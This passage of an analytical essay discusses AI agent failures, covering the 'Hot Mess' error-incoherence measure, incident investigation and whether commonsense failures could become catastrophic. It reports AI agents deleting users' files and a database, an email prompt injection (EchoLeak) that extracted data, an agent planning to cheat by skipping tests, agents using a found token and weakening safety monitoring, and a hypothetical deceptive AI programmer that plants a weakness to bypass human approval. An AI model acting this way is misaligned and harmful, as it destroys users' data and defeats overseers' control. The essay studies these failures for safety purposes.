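A value of 0 means the system errs in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose an agent has to renumber the pages of some documents. A run scores 1 if the agent keeps all the files and 0 if it loses any, so the correct result is always 1. The agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, so its average score is 0.70.

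error = (70 × 0² + 30 × 1²) / 100 = 0.30

bias² = (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09

variance = (70 × 0.30² + 30 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.21

error-incoherence = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

A worse agent succeeds in only 5 of 100 runs. Its error is 0.95, its bias² is about 0.90 and its variance is about 0.05, so its error-incoherence is 0.05. In both cases the answer equals the success rate, and this is no coincidence. If an agent succeeds with probability p, then

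error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single outcome that can only pass or fail, error-incoherence therefore equals the success rate, and it can't reveal a motive. The agent that loses files in 95 runs may be trying to get rid of them, or it may not recognize that anybody needs them. A consistent gap in understanding can produce the same score as a consistent wrong goal. MYCIN, for example, would have given the same wrong advice for every cholera patient, so its error-incoherence would have been 0, although it had no goal that competed with saving the patient.

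Repeated runs are more informative when an agent can fail in several ways. Suppose two agents each succeed in 5 of 100 runs. One deletes the syllabus in the other 95. The other divides its failures evenly between deleting the syllabus, deleting the lecture notes and scrambling the page numbers. If we give each outcome its own entry in a list and add up the squared errors, error-incoherence is 0.05 for the first agent and about 0.37 for the second. The second agent is probably just unreliable. The first has something specific wrong with it, but we can't tell from its score whether it lacks a fact or has an unwanted aim.

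### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The models took two multiple-choice exams, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. In SWE-bench, they worked as agents to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests the fixed code passed. The researchers also asked models a set of questions about matters such as being disconnected.

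The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the exams, they used ten different sets of worked examples and ran each set three times. For SWE-bench, they ran each of the 500 tasks 30 times.

The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length, they found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose because its answers varied so much, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time.

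This result adds information beyond the success rate, because error-incoherence across many questions doesn't depend on the success rate alone. Suppose a model answers ten easy questions repeatedly, always getting the same nine right and the same one wrong. Its success rate is 90 percent, but its error-incoherence is 0 because the error never varies. If it gets each of ten hard questions right half the time, its success rate is 50 percent and its error-incoherence is 0.5. The result suggests that failures on long tasks are more like those on the hard questions, so a single failure on a long task is a poor guide to what the agent would usually do.

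Harder questions also take more reasoning, so the researchers compared answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more and those with less reasoning than usual. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the answers with more reasoning were much less consistent. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them.

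The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, they learned to aim at the right point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

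Averaging several answers reduces the variance but does not change the bias. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, averaging ten answers cuts the variance from 0.21 to 0.021, while the squared bias stays at 0.09. This is little help to an agent that deletes files, because it can't average deletions.

### The dispute over the paper

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias in what a system is inclined to do. The smallest networks in the optimization experiment missed their target because they were too weak, and he argues that they were clearly not misaligned in what they were inclined to do.

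Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a propensity is a tendency to behave in some way and a lack of ability could cause such a tendency. That view is reasonable for predicting what a system will do but less helpful for repairing it, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies.

RobertM also objects that a ratio hides the amount of error. A nearly perfect model could have an error-incoherence close to 1, and he sees no reason to conclude that it would not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such a model would still be safer, because any goal it had not been trained to pursue would change from one run to the next. The formula supports RobertM at least for pass-or-fail outcomes, since an agent that destroys files once in 1,000 runs scores 0.999 regardless of why it did so.

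Sohl-Dickstein says that if a model behaved well during tests and pursued its own goal afterwards, this would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. But RobertM worries that such a model would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Repeated runs could expose it only if they included the circumstances in which it misbehaves. Inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that a model has no goal, either. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games, such as poker, is to play unpredictably.

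A second post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding about longer reasoning. Some questions may allow only one or two plausible answers after a short argument but several after a long one. The questions would then make longer reasoning go with more varied answers, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. The pattern could still help predict failures, but we would learn less from it about the models.

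One author conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between runs, and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein still points out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. Those were the optimization experiment and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. The third setting, the only one that tested working language models, gave a mixed result.

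### The deleted lecture notes as a thought experiment

Claude deleted William Baude's notes and syllabus during a renumbering task, and nobody has published repeated trials of that task. Suppose an investigator restored the folder, made several hundred copies and gave the same version of Claude the same request for each copy. The table shows roughly what to expect under four explanations of the deletion.

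| Explanation | Asked whether deletion would do harm | Told that no other copy exists | No longer urged to leave a tidy folder | Repeated many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude did not know that he still needed the files | Sees little harm | Stops deleting | Still deletes | Deletes in most runs |
| Claude knew but overlooked it | Sees the harm | Deletes much less often | Changes little | Deletes in some runs |
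| Training made Claude value tidiness too much | Sees the harm | May still delete | Deletes much less often | Deletes in most runs |
| A command was faulty | Sees the harm | Changes little | Changes little | Depends on what triggers the fault |

Claude would almost certainly say that deleting a professor's current syllabus does harm, which makes the first explanation unlikely. Suppose it then deleted files in 40 of 100 test runs. If adding a note to the folder saying that no other copy existed cut this to 5, while removing the pressure to tidy up left it at 38, an oversight would be the best explanation. If the note left it at 38 and removing the pressure cut it to 5, an alignment gap would be more likely. If each change on its own cut deletions to 5, the investigator still couldn't tell which it was, because an agent inclined to tidy up might also treat the note as an instruction.

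The column for repeated runs is the least helpful, because ignorance and a preference for tidiness would produce much the same result. The other comparisons still need repeated runs, because one run with the note and one without could easily differ by chance. A faulty command may be quicker to find by reading the log than by rerunning the task, because the log might show Claude planning to keep the files and then issuing a command that removed them.

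The deletion may also have been rare. If Claude deletes the files once in 100 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 runs is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

A tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, so 30 clean runs would not show that Baude had caused the problem himself or that a later version had fixed it.

### What an investigator would need

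This experiment requires knowing which system to rerun. According to Cross, nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or what interface gave it access to his files.

Even the user may not know which model acted. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a safety system automatically switched the developer to another model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed to it.

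Ezell and colleagues looked at how investigators handle accidents in fields such as aviation and listed the records that they would need for AI agents. The most useful ones for the four tests are these:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| All instructions, including the developer's hidden ones | Repeating the task and finding anything that urged the agent on |
| Everything the agent read, including replies from its tools | Establishing which facts it had |
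| Its written reasoning and actions, with times | Finding the step where it went wrong |
| The exact model version and settings | Rerunning the same system |
| The state of the tools and files before and after | Rebuilding the situation and spotting faulty tools |
| A history of changes to the model and the software around it | Checking whether an update introduced the fault |

Public incident databases contain almost none of this information. The records also contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports include an edited version by default and that developers keep the full version for investigators. Developers may not keep the full version for long, however. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers to keep nothing.

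Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from its user's, which would be a capability gap. Or it may have recognized the attacker's commands and followed them anyway, which looks more like an alignment gap. The researchers could not tell from public information which had happened. They wanted to see the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

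Written reasoning is useful because the model produces it before it acts. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they warn that such reasoning doesn't always match what led to the action, so finding no bad intentions in a log is only modest evidence that there were none.

A model's explanation after the event is even weaker evidence. In the apology that Tom's Hardware quoted, Claude blamed its "own carelessness", but it was replying to an upset user whose files were gone. A language model trained on human conversation would probably apologize in much the same words whatever had caused the loss.

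An investigator could test whether such an apology is evidence of what caused the failure by giving the same model two invented logs. In one, a bug in the file tool deletes the notes, and in the other, the agent deletes them to tidy the folder. If the model blames its own carelessness both times, its apology is not evidence of the cause. If it correctly identifies the bug, its explanation is at least worth checking against the real log, as any other reader's suggestion would be.

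## Whether commonsense failures could cause a catastrophe

Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity, which is far beyond deleted files or even fatal crashes. They argue that AI mistakes are unlikely to do harm on that scale, so they leave mistakes out of most of their safety plan. Any commonsense failure that comes from ignorance would count as a mistake. If they are right, such failures could do a lot of damage without threatening humanity as a whole.

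### The argument from safety engineering

The argument has four steps:

1. When a system makes a mistake, nobody is trying to cause the harm, so no adversary is looking for gaps in the safeguards.
2. Without an adversary, testing and other ordinary safety engineering can greatly reduce the risk, and should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.
3. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
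4. Severe harm from AI mistakes is therefore much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

Shah and colleagues add that places worth attacking usually have defences against attackers. These defences should stop blunders too, since a lock, for example, keeps people out whether or not they mean harm.

They admit that the third step holds partly because the threshold for severe harm is so high. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, yet it might not count as harm to humanity as a whole. A commonsense failure could therefore be catastrophic for a city without contradicting their argument.

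They recommend four remedies for mistakes. The first is to make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. The second is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and they cite the leaders of the United States and China, who affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Third, a separate system, which they call a shield, can check each of the AI's actions before it takes effect, as happened with an AI that controlled cooling in data centres. Fourth, developers can release a system in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do, and fix problems before using it where the stakes are higher.

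Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. The first is that an AI doing original research might invent something terrible without realizing it, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary ones). Most adults would not see that danger either, so missing it would show a lack of specialist knowledge rather than common sense. The second is military use, where competition may push countries to deploy AI despite the risk. Common sense matters more there, because somebody has to judge whether an alarming report is plausible.

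### What testing can establish

Testing works best on failures that are fairly common. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about

3 / n per hour

Testing alone could therefore show that a system meets the aviation target only after about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers avoid this by analysing the parts separately and adding backups that fail independently. Nobody can yet analyse the parts of a language model in the same way. A developer could run a million copies at once, which would cut the time to 3,000 hours, or about four months. But the copies would meet only the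 situations that testers had thought to include, and testers would probably not think to include a dead cockroach in a wine glass.

Safety engineering also probably works less well on AI mistakes than on human ones. Factory designers can predict how workers will cut corners, because they have long experience of people. AI errors are less familiar. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that people who have one skill often have similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI. She describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were a bit smaller than average. Several models did much worse, although most people who could do the arithmetic would still count the small kiwis. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls such errors local, because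 a model can answer one question perfectly and fail a similar one, and opaque, because users can't easily tell in advance which questions it will fail.

### Copies, speed and tight coupling

A careless employee usually makes one mistake at a time, but companies can run thousands of copies of an AI model, which may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose electricity companies use AI agents to reduce demand during a heatwave, and the agents disconnect the homes using the least power, treating them as empty. Almost any adult would realize that some of those homes belong to frail or poor people running only a fan. If this happened in one town, a few people might die before anyone noticed. If every electricity company in the country used the same model, people would die across the country on the same afternoon.

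Shared blind spots also weaken the checks. Suppose three checkers each miss a dangerous action once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they miss it together, and the chance stays close to one in 100. A shield should therefore differ from the agent it checks. It can be very simple, such as a rule that no agent may disconnect more than a few homes without a person's approval.

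Shah and colleagues also set aside structural risks, their term for harm that arises among many people, organizations or AI systems with no single one at fault. Their definition excludes harm that changing one system would have prevented. The heatwave is therefore not a structural risk, since correcting one model would have been enough to prevent the harm.

Running many copies of one AI system also has an advantage, because a single update can repair them all. A staged release can reveal a blind spot while few copies are running, but only if the conditions that expose it, such as a heatwave, occur during the trial.

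Agents can also act faster than people can step in. The agent that followed folder links into a live project deleted about 470 files a second, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even somebody watching the screen would have had little chance to react. Speed matters less when actions take effect after a delay. A storage service that waits a day before erasing anything gives people time to notice.

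The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one brings new parts and connections that can also fail. On Uber's test car, for example, the radar in Volvo's emergency braking system could interfere with Uber's own radar. The PocketOS incident also fits Perrow's account, because a login problem, a token with too many permissions and backups stored beside the database would each have done little harm alone.

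Perrow's work led researchers at Berkeley to study organizations that run dangerous systems and still avoid catastrophe, such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their record is good evidence that serious accidents are not inevitable. But those organizations have had decades to learn how their equipment fails, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Engineers can also loosen the coupling, as a backup in a separate account would have done for PocketOS. Perrow's argument also doesn't establish how large the accidents will be. Most might resemble the one at PocketOS, which hurt one company and its customers.

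Ordinary safety engineering can therefore probably contain most AI mistakes, but only where people apply it. The companies in these cases had often left out cheap, well-known precautions.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning up the chain of command. He suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

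Petrov later said he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Some of his doubt came from expertise, since he was an engineer who knew that the system was new and had faults. But his reasoning about the number of missiles was close to common sense, because anyone who knew that the Soviet Union would retaliate could see that it made little sense to start a nuclear war with so few. Oko could only detect what looked like launches, much as ETS's voice recognition could only compare voices. ETS's reviewers, unlike Petrov, accepted an implausible result without questioning it.

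Petrov may not have prevented a war, because his superiors might have doubted the warning too, and the decision to retaliate was theirs. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket put Russian nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes before they stood down, so a false warning can pass far up the chain of command without causing a launch. One officer's good judgement also doesn't show that people generally judge such warnings better than machines do. A simple rule to wait until ground radar had confirmed the missiles would have given the right answer without requiring common sense.

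The episode does weaken the claim that safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Rival countries have had nuclear weapons for roughly 75 years without an accidental nuclear war. By the same calculation as for aircraft, this record establishes with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly chance has been below about

3 / 75 = 0.04

or 4 percent. At 4 percent a year, a war would become more likely than not within 17 years. The true chance may be far lower, but the absence of a war so far can't show that it is. And in 1983, one of the safeguards was a man who departed from the procedure.

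### Whether progress removes the problem

AI has quickly become more capable, which was Shah and colleagues' first remedy. It has performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest and helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) contrast such results with failures on questions most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

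The Google DeepMind test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, these five passed an average of only 85.8 percent of families.

That result would have been worse if the errors had fallen at random. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row for only

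0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families, as one would expect if models have blind spots. For a company that runs many copies of a model, this is the more dangerous pattern, because a task that defeats one copy will often defeat the others.

The test makes models look worse than they are in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. It is also weak evidence about common sense, because only four of the 136 families are about commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent) among these errors. Perception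 errors show a capability gap, but a model that makes them may still have adequate common sense.

Rojas points out that small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time has slightly less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. In practice, it may notice and correct some of its errors.

Reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline customer service tasks and 165 general tasks such as web research. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. The models often failed a task they had completed on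 another run. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

However, the newest models broke far fewer of the rules in the customer service tasks, such as the one against unauthorized changes, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues keep this measure out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. It is probably more relevant to the risk of a catastrophe than the overall score is. An agent that books the right flight on only four runs out of five is annoying, but its inconsistency is harmless if on the fifth run it just says that it couldn't book the flight.

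Even a large improvement per task can leave more failures in total, because people also use AI more. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Tasks per year | Failures per task | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the error rate falls tenfold while use rises a hundredfold, the number of failures rises tenfold, for example from 1,000 to 10,000 a year. If one failure in a million were catastrophic, we would expect a catastrophe about once in 1,000 years at first and once in 100 years later. That proportion could fall as companies add safeguards, or rise as they trust agents with more important work. We can't tell which is happening from a falling share of capability failures in the incident databases.

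The larger total also doesn't make AI the worse choice. If people did the same 100 million tasks and failed at one in 1,000, they would fail 100,000 times. But unlike those people, copies of a model might not make their errors independently.

### Why misaligned goals may be the larger danger

Someone can accept nearly all of this and still worry mainly about misaligned goals, because a capable system with a goal of its own would look for gaps in the safeguards that a blundering agent would find only by chance.

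Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. In their example, developers reward an AI programmer according to how many of its code changes go into use. It learns to increase that number instead of writing good code. While people check its work closely, most of what it writes looks fine, so they give it more permissions and less supervision. It then plants a weakness that lets it put code into use without their approval.

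Such a system could defeat the remedies that work on mistakes. It could behave well in tests and throughout a staged release until it had the permissions it needed, and it could search for harmful actions that a shield fails to catch. Greater capability, which corrects ignorance, would make it better at both. The harm would also be harder to stop once people noticed it. The agents in the heatwave would reconnect the homes when told to, but a system whose goal was to cut the power would try to stop people from restoring it.

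Shah and colleagues are much less certain that a system of this kind will arise. They think AI will very likely learn to plan ahead, and they describe flawed training rewards as very common. But they rate the chance that training produces a harmful long-term goal through misgeneralization as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and as of 2025 they had seen no example of it. Even if most future failures look like industrial accidents, as *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests, a rarer danger can do more harm if safeguards don't contain it. For harm to humanity as a whole, Shah and colleagues' ranking seems right.

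Their first premise, that a mistake involves no adversary, is weaker for agents that keep trying when something blocks them. An agent with no hostile aim may treat a safeguard as another obstacle to finishing its task. The PocketOS agent did this when it used a token it had found elsewhere, and the OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitoring may have done the same. Neither case needs a hidden goal to explain it, but in both, agents got past a limit that would stop an ordinary blunder. A mistaken agent like this can be nearly as hard to contain as a hostile one, at least until someone explains the mistake to it.

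Common sense also matters in the systems that guard against misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI's help to supervise very capable systems, because people alone could not keep up with their scale and speed. An AI monitor might see the programmer in their example plant its weakness and fail to recognise that a routine change should not need a way round human approval. The monitor's commonsense failure would then let through a danger that began with the programmer's alignment gap.
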